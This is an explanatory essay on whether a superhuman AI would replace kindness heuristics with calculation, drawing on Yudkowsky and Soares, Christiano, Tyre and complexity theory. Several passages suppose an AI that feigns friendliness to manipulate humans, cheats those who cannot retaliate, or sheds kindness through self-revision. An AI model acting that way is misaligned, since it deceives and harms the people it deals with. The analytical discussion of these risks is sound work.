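# Would a superhuman mind calculate instead of being kind, or would it still run on heuristics?

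## What is the claim that a superintelligence would replace kindness with calculation?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would outperform the best humans at nearly every kind of mental work. AI safety researchers disagree about how one would treat people if it were unaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those its developers meant to give it. They disagree partly because they have different views of where human kindness comes from. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they often help strangers, and even animals, who can do nothing for them in return. That could be mild evidence that intelligence and kindness go together. Human kindness could also be an accident of limited brains. On this view, people help their friends without calculating what they will gain because the calculation is slow and easy to get wrong, and a mind with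 enough computing power would calculate instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think kindness is an accident of roughly this sort. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They explain their view of kindness in the book's online supplement, relying on a contrast between two ways of making a decision.

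### Heuristics, search and a borrowed ladder

Suppose a neighbour asks to borrow Ana's ladder. She says yes at once, because she lends things to neighbours who bring them back. Her rule is a heuristic, a quick rule or learned response that usually gives a good result without her having to work out the consequences. Applying the rule takes almost no thought, but forming it took years of lending and borrowing, her parents' example, and a very long history of primates living in groups. Computer scientists call this cached, or amortized, computation. Evolution, learning or training does the work in advance and stores the result, so that each later decision takes little computation.

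Ana could have searched instead. She would have generated options on the spot (lend, refuse, lend until Sunday, ask for a deposit), predicted the consequences of each and compared them. She would have considered whether he was likely to fall off and blame her, whether he would feed her cat in August, and who on the street would hear about it if she refused. People usually call this calculation when it concerns dealings with other people, and they rarely mean it as a compliment.

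An ideal optimizer is an imagined agent that always finds the best action for its goal without using any time or computation. Theorists use it as a standard for judging real decisions. A superintelligence, if anyone builds one, will be a physical machine with a finite number of chips, and much of the dispute comes from treating the two as the same.

Kindness here means giving weight to someone else's interests without first working out whether you will benefit. Ana is kind if her neighbour's leaking gutter matters to her before she has asked what she would gain by helping.

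### Where Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness came from

*Human Values Are Contingent*, a page of the book's supplement, begins with early hominids' need to predict one another. They competed and formed alliances, so each needed to know who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are too complicated for a hominid to work out from scratch, but each hominid had a brain much like its rivals' and could use it as a template, pretending to be a rival and seeing what thoughts came up. Yudkowsky and Soares think this pretending affected the pretender's own feelings. For example, a person who sees a rock land on someone else's toe imagines the pain, feels a little of it, and winces.

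Yudkowsky had given an earlier version in *Sympathetic Minds*, on the website Read the Sequences. He distinguishes empathy, which is running one's own brain to predict another's, from sympathy, which is hurting when the other hurts. He argues that evolution did not give humans a tidier motive, such as an abstract wish that their relatives should get what they want, because that would need a whole definition of "wanting". The machinery for mirroring others already existed, and sympathy was a short step from it. Sympathy also leads to more kinds of help than a narrow urge does. Vampire bats that donate blood to one another and get it back later exchange only one kind of favour, whereas a creature that smiles when its friends smile will help them in many ways and be owed more favours in return.

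In a short passage of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendship, romantic love and family love blurred together into general goodwill in humans because evolution took shortcuts at one particular stage of brain development. They write that humans do many things by heuristic "that a mind could in principle do through explicit ...", and that kindness evolved before humans were smart enough to solve the same problems by reasoning. As an alternative, they imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in larger groups. These aliens might have exact kinship instincts, under which one individual counts as 50 percent related and another as 12.5 percent. They might form alliances only on the basis of shared genes or explicit agreements, and never develop a feeling of kinship that could extend to anyone.

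None of this is experimental evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story about wincing as a guess, and they concede that the real history is probably more complicated and may have begun long before primates. The alien example shows that a mind without general goodwill is conceivable, which few people would deny, but not how common such minds would be.

The same page of the supplement contains a separate argument. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors, does not start from a humanlike brain. An AI has no toes and no pain nerves, so it cannot learn what a stubbed toe is like by imagining stubbing its own. If that is right, an AI would not acquire kindness the way humans do. But this would apply equally to slow and fast AIs, so it gives no reason to think that extra computing power makes a mind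 less kind.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has debated the question with Soares online, attributes to Yudkowsky a list of about ten contingent facts behind human kindness, and gives six. Humans need to trade favours. They are not smart enough to track favours and kinship explicitly. They tend to be allied with the people near them, so they have reason to be nice to whoever is around. They use empathy to model one another. They had religion and a belief in objective moral truth, for contingent reasons. Finally, evolution did not keep optimizing humans for long after they became smart enough for their reasoning about advantage to make the kindness heuristics redundant.

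Selection can preserve a trait only if the trait changes what an animal does. Suppose a hominid can work out when helping its allies benefits it, and already helps them in those cases. Warm feelings toward its allies would then change its behavior only by making it help when helping does it more harm than good, so under continued selection the feelings would fade. According to Yudkowsky, humans became clever too recently for this to have happened.

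Christiano reports the list in order to dispute it, so his account is not neutral. But Yudkowsky and Soares name two of the same kinds of limit themselves in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, a companion page of the supplement. They think it was plausibly important that humans evolved in tribal groups with a limited ability to deceive others and to track how closely members were related.

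### Three claims in one argument

Most of the contingencies on Yudkowsky's list, such as religion and nearby allies, have little to do with brainpower. The ones about tracking favours, tracking kinship and reasoning about advantage do, and they add up to an argument with three steps:

1. Kindness is a substitute for costly calculation. Humans give weight to their friends' interests by default because they cannot keep the accounts.
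2. A more capable mind could afford the calculation.
3. Such a mind would then drop the kindness, and would help others only where helping pays.

Even if kindness began as a substitute for calculation, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would replace it with calculation, because a trait's origin does not fix what it does now. If Ana had a machine that could forecast every consequence of lending the ladder, she might use it to choose a safer ladder for the neighbour, but she would not obviously stop caring whether he fell. Something else would have to remove the kindness, and the sources describe two ways this could happen. One is continued optimization, as in the screening-off story, where developers keep training AI systems as they get smarter, whereas evolution had little time to do this to humans. Christiano finds this the most persuasive part of Yudkowsky's case, though he thinks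 it works only if kindness is a handicap in training. The other is self-revision. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that started out with some kindness might not preserve it as it became smarter and changed itself.

In another version of the argument, the mind never develops kindness in the first place. The mathematical aliens could calculate kinship before they needed general goodwill, so they never developed it. Soares argues similarly in *Niceness is unnatural* that there are many ways to do what niceness did for human ancestors without being nice, and he attributes the particular human form of it to the ancestral environment and a brain short of calories. Which version applies to an AI depends on when its values form. If they form after it can already calculate well, it may be like the aliens. If it picks up something like kindness early in training, from human writing or human approval,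 the argument needs a reason why it would later lose that kindness.

A mind that only calculates need not look hostile. Yudkowsky describes a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, that still has to deal with humans to get them. It models the humans as parts of its environment, predicts how they will react to various stimuli, and does whatever will make them feel favourable towards it, which might include smiling. He says unsympathetic aliens might keep treaties for fear of reprisal, and might even cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each party gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A human could easily take such a mind for a friend until the human had nothing left to offer it.

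### Does the argument assume an ideal optimizer?

Yudkowsky calls the paperclip maximizer an expected utility maximizer. Such an agent scores every available action by the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and takes the action with the highest score. Taken literally, this requires listing all the actions and all their outcomes, which only an ideal optimizer can do. An ideal optimizer has no reason to keep any heuristic, kind or unkind, because it can always find the right answer without effort.

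The argument has a gap when it is applied to a physical superintelligence. It is nearly a truism that a more capable mind could do more calculation. But the conclusion that it would drop kindness requires that it could calculate enough, in nearly all of its dealings with others, to do better than the quick rule does. If some of those dealings remain too complicated to compute, the machine has a reason to use heuristics there, just as Ana does, and being much smarter than Ana does not settle what those heuristics are.

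Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that their case may need much less than an ideal optimizer. Some of the calculations early humans could not manage were modest, such as tracking who owes whom a meal and how closely two people are related, and an ordinary database could keep both. An AI could be far from perfect and still outdo a hominid at this. Other parts of social life look harder. Whether an ally will defect next year depends on what the ally expects, and the ally may be just as clever and may be trying to be unpredictable. So a good deal depends on whether kindness replaced bookkeeping or calculations about people who were calculating too. Yudkowsky's list has examples of bookkeeping, while the supplement's remark about deception points towards the second kind.

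### Eli Tyre's version, and his second thoughts

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue from 2023, contains the plainest statement of the argument about computing requirements. In it, Eli Tyre questions another writer on AI risk about whether training an AI on human ratings would end in disaster. The other writer claims that an AI is general only to the extent that it works by search, meaning that it uses a model of the world to look for plans aimed at some concept it has learned. Hard-coded urges, the writer says, do not generalize in this way. On this view, humans are big jumbles of search and urges, and AI systems will probably have fewer urges.

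Tyre was not sure. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, seemed fairly general to him, and he guessed that it was closer to a pile of overlapping heuristics than to a planner. But he was willing to suppose that no heuristics would be left at the limit of training, "unless the AGI just doesn't have the computational capacity" for search to beat them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human breadth.) He thought that humans would also lie and calculate personal advantage much more if they had the capacity. Both take a lot of computation, and other humans can catch people who do them badly, so actually caring about one's friends can compete with "always be calculating your personal advantage". He expected an AI with more capacity to rely less on things like caring.

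He almost immediately qualified this, guessing that a brain of any size will face some problems for which doing things the "proper" way is too inefficient and simple heuristics or values work better. So he conceded that step 2 of the argument has exceptions for every mind.

He then partly withdrew the concession, suggesting that a capable enough mind might have a flexible, general process for judging the right level of approximation for each problem. The same mind could then reason the proper way or the quick way, using "whatever level of cognition makes sense in any given micro-situation". It would still use heuristics, but only where it judged them suitable. Tyre's partner had allowed for something similar, instincts that an AI deliberately writes into itself to save computation, and thought them very different from the instincts that evolution leaves behind.

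The suggestion is probably the best way to defend the replacement claim without assuming an ideal optimizer, but it faces two difficulties. First, judging how much thought a problem deserves itself takes thought, which the theory of resource-rational decision-making takes into account. Second, people already do what Tyre describes. Ana lends a ladder without thinking but would think very hard before lending her savings, and nobody concludes that she was not really being kind about the ladder. A mind that decides case by case how much to deliberate could give weight to others by default in most of its cases or in none of them, and Tyre's account doesn't settle which.

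A reader of the dialogue noticed that Tyre's claim about lying could mean two things. Tyre might mean that present-day humans would lie more if someone gave them extra computing power, which the reader thought was too strong, except perhaps for some people. Or he might mean that humans who had evolved with more computing power would have a weaker habit of caring about their friends. The reader found this plausible, but noted that the ability to detect lies might have grown along with the ability to tell them. If the two keep pace, a bigger brain gives liars no advantage. Neither side of the exchange offers data, and Tyre himself puts limited weight on any forecast about very advanced systems.

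### Mill's almanac and Hare's archangel

Moral philosophers debated a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to machines. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill defended the view that actions are right when they promote general happiness. Critics objected that nobody has time to calculate an action's effects on everyone's happiness before acting. Mill replied that people had had the whole of human history to learn what actions tend to lead to. He compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanac, a book of astronomical tables that sailors used to find their position. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors cannot stop to do the astronomy at sea, so they set out with the calculations already done.

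Mill's almanac contains calculations done in advance, and he saw nothing irrational in relying on it. His defence does not seem to apply to a sailor who can do the astronomy instantly, and the argument about superintelligence relies on this exception. But faster calculation has not made such tables obsolete. Satellite-navigation receivers store a list of approximate satellite orbits, also called an almanac, to avoid searching the whole sky for a signal.

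In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the British moral philosopher R. M. Hare describes two extreme kinds of moral thinker. His "archangel" is close to an ideal optimizer, with superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. In a new situation, it considers all the consequences of every possible action and works out what to do, without needing rules, habits or moral intuitions. His "prole" is close to a creature made only of heuristics. It cannot reason critically and relies entirely on intuitions and principles that came from others. Hare thought that real people resemble each of them to different degrees at different times.

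But Hare's archangel gives everyone's preferences the same weight as its own, and calculates how to satisfy them impartially. It has given up the rules but kept the concern for others that they served. So a mind that drops its heuristics becomes a danger to people only if its goals already leave them out. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an AI's goals would leave people out, chiefly because they think developers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they intend. They use the argument about computing power only to argue that habits of kindness would not hold such an AI back.

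## Can any physical mind work out the full consequences of its actions?

Hare's archangel, a thought experiment, sees every consequence without effort. The computer scientist Alan Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to the fallacy of assuming that real minds work this way, so that when a mind meets a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) opens with this remark and discusses how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. That growth bears on step 2 of the argument about kindness, the claim that a more capable mind would have the time and memory to calculate.

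### How fast the possibilities multiply

Ana has four options when her neighbour asks for the ladder. Suppose four things could happen after each option, and four more after each of those. There are 16 possible futures after two steps, about a million after ten and about a trillion after twenty. In general, if every step allows b possibilities, d steps allow b^d paths.

Extra computing power therefore adds little foresight. If there are b choices at each step, a computer that can examine N paths can look log N / log b steps ahead, so making it k times faster adds only log k / log b steps. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives an average b of about 35 for chess. The base-10 logarithm of 35 is about 1.54, so a computer a million times faster gains 6/1.54, or about 3.9 steps, which is not quite two moves by each player. A computer 10^30 times faster gains about 19 steps.

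In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) estimated how long a machine would need to calculate every variation of a chess game. He assumed 30 legal moves per turn, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for a move and its reply, and 10^120 variations for a game of 40 such pairs. He wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his figures actually give about 10^106. By contrast, he said, two players with the "unlimited intellect" that game theory assumes would look at the pieces for a moment, and then one would resign or offer a draw.

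Counting paths can exaggerate the work, though, because different paths often lead to the same situation. Shannon estimated that chess has only about 10^43 possible positions. Dynamic programming works out the best action once for each situation, however many paths lead there. If the planner always knows exactly which situation it is in, and there are K situations, K actions and K time steps, finding the best plan takes on the order of K^4 operations, a number that does not grow exponentially with K (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*).

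The trouble is the size of K. If a planner describes the world with 100 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^100 possible situations, or about 10^30, and 100 facts would cover only a small part of a street.

Some problems have a shortcut that makes search unnecessary. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a player can write the size of each pile in binary, check whether each column contains an even number of ones, and play perfectly without looking ahead. Shannon doubted that anyone would find such a formula for chess, because its rules are too arbitrary, and nobody has found one for deciding how to treat one's neighbours.

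### What pruning buys

Chess programs do not examine every line of play. Suppose a player has found a move that guarantees at least a draw. She then considers a second move and sees that her opponent could answer it by winning her queen and the game. She can reject the second move without checking her opponent's other replies, because it is already worse than the first. The alpha-beta algorithm applies this reasoning throughout the tree of possible moves.

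Marsland gives the formula that Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved for the ideal case. With W moves per position and a search D steps deep, the program must examine W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1 final positions, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For 35 moves and eight steps, a full search examines about 2.25 trillion final positions, while the ideal search examines 3,001,249. Because the exponent is half as large, the same computer can look about twice as far ahead.

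| Possibilities per step | Extra computing power | Extra steps, full search | Extra steps, ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10^6 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 35 | 10^30 times | 19 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 10^6 times | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10^30 times | 10 | 20 |

Doubling the depth is a large gain, but it depends on examining the best move first in every position, before the program knows which move is best. Programs therefore guess, using heuristics. Marsland describes several, such as trying captures first, or trying a move that has just refuted a different line of play. With the worst possible ordering, pruning saves nothing, as the University of St Andrews' *Theoretical Results* notes. Real chess programs come close to perfect ordering, according to *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, so their heuristics are evidently very good, and the search is efficient because of them.

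A program also needs a heuristic for judging the positions where it stops looking. Shannon suggested adding up the pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus some adjustments. Stopping can still mislead the program. Marsland describes a position in which a program is bound to lose its queen but can delay the loss by giving up pawns. A program searching eight steps ahead gives up four pawns and counts the queen as saved, because the loss now falls beyond the last step it examined. Someone calculating whether to betray an ally could make the same kind of mistake if the gains came early and the reprisal came one step too late to be counted.

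Alpha-beta also relies on the opponent choosing whatever is worst for the player, which is a safe assumption in chess. Most of what Ana's neighbour wants has nothing to do with making her life worse, so she cannot discard possibilities by assuming he will do whatever is worst for her.

### Hidden facts and other planners

So far the planner has known exactly what situation it is in, but people rarely do. Ana knows that her neighbour returned the drill late, not whether he is careless.

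Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows like a fixed power of its size, such as n^2, and intractable if the time grows exponentially, like 2^n. Aaronson compares the difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

Planning with hidden facts seems to be computationally intractable. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the planner gets only noisy clues about the true situation. In one of Dobson and colleagues' examples, parents must decide when to feed a baby. They cannot observe hunger, so they go by fussing and the time since the last feed. Because no single clue is conclusive, the best decision may depend on the entire history of clues and actions, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

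Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan in such a problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only in exponential time. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has proved that no fast method exists, but Aaronson calls that conjecture extremely secure.

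The problem gets harder when several agents act on different information. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; the result dates from the early 2000s) studies agents who share a goal but each see only part of the situation, like two robots pushing a box who cannot stop to talk. Finding their best joint plan is NEXP-complete, which means that no tractable method exists, and this is proven without relying on any conjecture. In the worst case, the time needed is probably doubly exponential, an exponential of an exponential.

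These robots are on the same side and have trouble only because each must decide what to do about everything it might see, without knowing what the other has seen. If they could share every observation freely, the problem would reduce to one for a single planner, according to the survey *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that machines can transfer data and states of computation directly to one another, which human brains cannot. Copies of one superintelligence might therefore avoid much of this difficulty among themselves, but they would still face it with anyone whose mind they could not read.

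If the agents want different things, the usual tool for predicting them is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one, but finding one can be hard. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts that Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the problem is PPAD-complete for games with four players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to two players. A PPAD-complete problem always has a solution, but every known general method may need exponential time to find it.

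Settling for a nearly exact equilibrium does not help much, since finding a fairly close approximation is PPAD-complete too. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) covers rougher approximations, which a computer can find in quasi-polynomial time, meaning time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. Aviad Rubinstein showed that a much faster method for finding these is unlikely to exist.

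Besides, if the players cannot find the equilibrium either, there is little reason to think they are playing it, and a mind that did compute it could still predict them wrongly. A related idea, the correlated equilibrium, is easy to compute, but someone has to provide a shared signal. The signal tells each player what to do, as a traffic light does, and nobody gains by ignoring it.

### An agent that no computer can run

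AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined, faces the most general form of the problem because it does not know what kind of world it is in. Roughly, it considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, discards the programs that its observations rule out, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest.

No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a computer cannot even produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle eventually on AIXI's choice. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Either choice is then fine, but it is hard to find out that they are tied. Leike and Hutter avoided this problem by accepting an action within a small margin of the best and changing how they defined long-run value. For that version,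 a program's guesses do settle, but nobody can tell when they have.

AIXI is an extreme case because it has to be ready for every computable world, while an AI that deals with people has to cope with only one. No engineer needs to build AIXI. Still, the result shows that machines don't get closer to the ideal optimizer, in its most general form, as they get faster.

The American philosopher Christopher Cherniak thought that his colleagues' theories idealized people. Cherniak (1983) recommended replacing ideal rationality with a theory of minimal rationality that a creature with limited memory and time could satisfy. In his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, he considers how long it would take to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent, a problem that involves no unknown worlds or other agents. The obvious method is a truth table, with one line for every combination of true and false.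 For 138 independent beliefs, fewer than most people have, the table has 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41. Even if a computer checked each line in the time that light takes to cross a proton, it would not finish in 20 billion years, which was then an estimate of the age of the universe.

Physics limits how much even a better computer could calculate. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives a limit from quantum mechanics, in which the energy available to a machine limits how fast it can change from one state to another. A one-kilogram computer that turned all its mass into usable energy could perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, and dividing the energy among many processors would not raise the total. Lloyd stresses that engineers may never get near this limit. If they did, and if examining a path took only one operation, the machine could look about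 38 steps ahead in chess in a year without pruning, or 19 moves by each player. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that all the matter in the universe could have performed about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, which coincidentally matches Shannon's count of chess games.

### What worst-case results leave open

A complexity result of this kind describes only the hardest cases of a problem, and a truth table is the crudest way to check beliefs for consistency. Modern programs for this kind of logic problem often handle many thousands of variables, because the formulas people care about tend to have structure that the programs can exploit. The programs still fail on some quite small formulas.

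Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube as an example of computing power replacing human shortcuts. The fastest human solvers memorize dozens or hundreds of set sequences and take around 50 moves. Computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, and none takes more than 20. Griffiths argues that people break problems into subgoals because their computation is limited, and that a machine with enough computation could plan all the way to the final goal. So enough computing power can make some heuristics unnecessary. But the cube has a fixed set of positions, its full state is visible, and it doesn't react to the solver. Even here, the shortest solutions are stored in an enormous lookup table, which is cached computation.

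Some planning problems with hidden facts are also tractable. Dobson and colleagues consider problems in which a guess based on the clues has at least some fixed probability of being right, whatever the true situation. If that probability is one in ten, 44 clues give about a 99 percent chance that at least one guess was right. The planner cannot tell which guess was right, but it can track how likely each recent guess is to have been the right one, and it need not remember the entire history. Dobson and colleagues proved that this is enough to find a nearly optimal plan in quasi-polynomial time. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) reached a similar result under a stricter condition. For agents who act separately, Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) identified useful classes of problem that a computer can solve perfectly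 in polynomial time.

So a planner can manage hidden facts if it keeps getting evidence about them. The exponent in Dobson and colleagues' running time is inversely proportional to the probability of a correct guess, so halving that probability doubles the exponent. Babies show when they are hungry, but a business partner who is planning to leave, or a rival AI, may be very good at hiding their intentions, and the better they hide them, the harder the planner's problem becomes. The theorem also assumes that the planner already knows how each action changes the world, and nobody has a complete account of how actions affect people.

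### What more computing cannot supply

Some of the difficulty comes from missing information, which more computing can't supply. If the neighbour lost his job this morning and has told nobody, Ana can't discover it by thinking harder. A superintelligence might be far better than any human at finding evidence by asking him, watching him or breaking into his email, but this takes time and may reveal what it is doing.

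People can also hide things deliberately, and when hiding is much easier than finding, a weak party can keep a secret from a much stronger one. For example, multiplying two large numbers is easy, but the fastest known method for recovering them from the result takes impractically long on ordinary computers. Aaronson notes that most encryption on the internet depends on this gap. The gap may not last, since a large quantum computer could close it for this problem, and nobody has proved that ordinary computers cannot.

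Chaos sets another limit, because tiny errors in measuring the starting state of a chaotic system, such as the weather, grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about 20 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings. A faster computer doesn't help once measurement error limits the forecast. It's unclear whether social life is chaotic in the mathematical sense, but small accidents, such as who happens to attend a meeting, sometimes have large effects.

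### Favours and betrayals

Yudkowsky's explanation of kindness includes the idea that early humans could not keep track of favours and kinship. A group of 150 people, roughly the number of stable relationships that the anthropologist Robin Dunbar thought a human could maintain, contains 150 × 149 / 2 = 11,175 pairs. That is far too many for a hominid to track, but a phone could do it easily. If every pair exchanged a favour each day for fifty years, the record would have about 200 million entries and take up a few gigabytes. Recording kinship would add only one number per pair.

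Suppose one member cheats another out of some money and wants to know everything that will follow. Each of the other 148 might side with the victim, side with the cheat or stay out of it. Those first reactions alone have 3^148 possible combinations, or more than 10^70. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could not list them all in a trillion years.

A mind can forecast without checking every possibility. It can simulate a few thousand plausible reactions and average the results, and the accuracy of that average depends on the number of simulations rather than the number of possibilities. This makes much ordinary forecasting feasible, but it requires a good model of how each person reacts, and here each person's reaction depends on guesses about everyone else's. Whether Ana shuns the cheat depends on whether she expects others to, and on whether she thinks the cheat was counting on her to forgive.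 Sampling also tends to miss rare outcomes, and the outcome that ruins the cheat may be one of them.

Keeping count of favours and relatives is the easy part, but no physical mind can work out the full effects of a betrayal among people who are also planning, unless the case has a structure that simplifies the calculation.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require a superintelligence to work out the full consequences of its actions, however. To gain by cheating a human, it only has to see far enough ahead to do better than it would by being honest, and seeing four steps further can be decisive against someone who sees two. Humans would also be slower than it and probably easier to read, so it may be able to forecast their behavior. The limits on prediction matter most for long-term consequences and for dealings with minds about as capable as its own. Even there, they show only that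 the machine will need some quick rules, which could include "keep your promises" or "cheat only those who cannot retaliate".

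## When is a heuristic the best choice for a mind with limited resources?

Every physical mind needs some quick rules, but that doesn't settle how many, or whether a much faster mind would keep the ones people live by. Ana lends the ladder without thinking, and she may be right to, given the time and effort that thinking would take. Economists and computer scientists have worked since the 1950s on how to tell when it is right to act without thinking things through, and their answer depends on quantities that change as a mind gets faster.

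### From "good enough" to the best program

Under the classical theory of rational choice, a rational person takes the action with the highest expected utility. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, thought this was too much for a human brain. In the mid-1950s he proposed that people satisfice, a word that combines "satisfy" and "suffice", by going through their options until they find one that is good enough. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone who can choose among seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. If the second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, she can take it without looking at the other five. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer found that 97 percent of 628 used-car dealers set prices by a form of satisficing. Most started in the middle of the price range for comparable cars and cut the price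 by about 3 percent if the car had not sold after 24 days.

Satisficing doesn't specify how long a person should search before settling. The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested a way to decide. He used "type I" rationality for maximizing expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort, and "type II" rationality for maximizing it after taking into account the time and effort of thinking. By the type II standard, stopping early can be the best choice. Good also wrote the 1965 paper that introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Type II rationality gives such machines a reason to limit their thinking too.

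Type II rationality leaves out the thought needed to decide how much to think. In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian addressed this by evaluating programs instead of individual decisions. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if it performs at least as well as any other program the machine could run. As Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, this replaces the search for the best action with a search for the best algorithm for choosing actions. The time a program spends deciding how to think counts against its score, as all its computing time does.

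Unlike the ideal optimizer, a bounded-optimal program can exist, because on any given machine some program must do at least as well as all the others. But the best program depends on the machine. One that suits a brain running on twenty watts may suit a data center poorly, so bounded optimality gives no general reason to expect a mind to keep its heuristics when it gains computing power.

### The formula and its cost term

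Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to human psychology. Suppose H is the set of all the procedures that a particular mind could use to make a decision. The best procedure, h*, is the one that maximizes this difference:

h* = argmax over h in H of ( E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of running h] )

E stands for the expected, or average, value. The cost depends on how long the procedure runs, how much of the mind's capacity it uses, and what else the mind could have done with that capacity. Lieder and Griffiths call the members of H heuristics, but the formula doesn't require them to be simple. H can also include a long search, which is the best choice if its better results outweigh its extra cost.

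They propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved this equation for most decisions, so a person can usually rely on a simple rule without having to discover it on the spot. Solving the equation in one's head for each choice would defeat its purpose. The simple rules are cached computation, which the formula shows is worthwhile when similar decisions come up often and the answer doesn't change much from one to the next.

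Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how close people come to the best possible use of their brains. Sometimes people think too much. In laboratory tests where participants judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and try to earn as many points per second as they can, they tend to collect more evidence than the best strategy requires.

### When thinking further is worth it

The formula compares whole procedures. To decide whether to take one more step of thought, a mind needs the value of computation, which Russell and Eric Wefald defined in the early 1990s as the expected improvement in the decision from doing one more computation and then continuing optimally, minus the loss from the time and resources that computation uses. A rational thinker continues only while some available computation has a positive value.

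*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) used an experiment that makes the steps of planning visible. Participants see a map whose locations hide gains and losses. They can click on a location to uncover it for a fee, and each click stands for one step of planning. They can stop at any time and choose a path, after which they can't uncover any more locations.

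Suppose one path is certain to yield 10, and another yields either 0 or 16 with equal chances. Without looking, the player should take the sure 10, because the other path averages 8. If she looks first, she takes the 16 half the time and the 10 otherwise, for an average of 13. Looking is therefore worth 3, so she should click if the fee is lower. If the uncertain path yields either 0 or 9 instead, looking is worth nothing, because she would take the sure 10 whatever she found.

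The same holds for calculation about other people. If Ana would lend her neighbour the ladder whatever she concluded, calculating what she stands to gain wastes time. The calculation is useful only if it sometimes leads her to refuse and those refusals turn out well often enough.

### A kind default against a calculator

An agent that is kind by default keeps its promises and helps when asked, without working out whether this serves its goals. Suppose the default is the wrong choice, judged by those goals, in 1 percent of cases, and each mistake loses the agent 50 units of whatever it values. The average loss is 0.5 units per case, so perfect calculation could gain at most that much. The agent should therefore keep the default if calculating uses up 2 units per case, but calculate if it uses up only 0.2.

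So far the example supports the argument that a more capable mind would drop kindness, since a tenfold reduction in the resources needed for thinking was enough to reverse the result. But it assumed that the calculator never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that the calculator is wrong in 1 percent of cases and loses 60 each time, slightly more than the default loses from a mistake, because wrongly betraying someone also makes enemies. It then loses an average of 0.6 per case, before counting the resources it uses to think.

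| Way of deciding | Loss from mistakes, per case | Cost of thinking, per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind default | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Perfect calculation, expensive | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Perfect calculation, cheap | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Calculation with 1 percent errors, free | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

If thinking doesn't reduce the payoff, the calculator needs an error rate below about 0.83 percent to beat the default. If thinking reduces the payoff by 0.2 per case, it needs one below 0.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and others would favour the calculator, but they illustrate why a default that is usually right is hard to beat. Over 10,000 cases, the default is wrong in 100. If the calculator finds all of those but wrongly recommends a betrayal in another 100, half of its recommendations to betray are mistakes, and following them gains 5,000 and loses 6,000.

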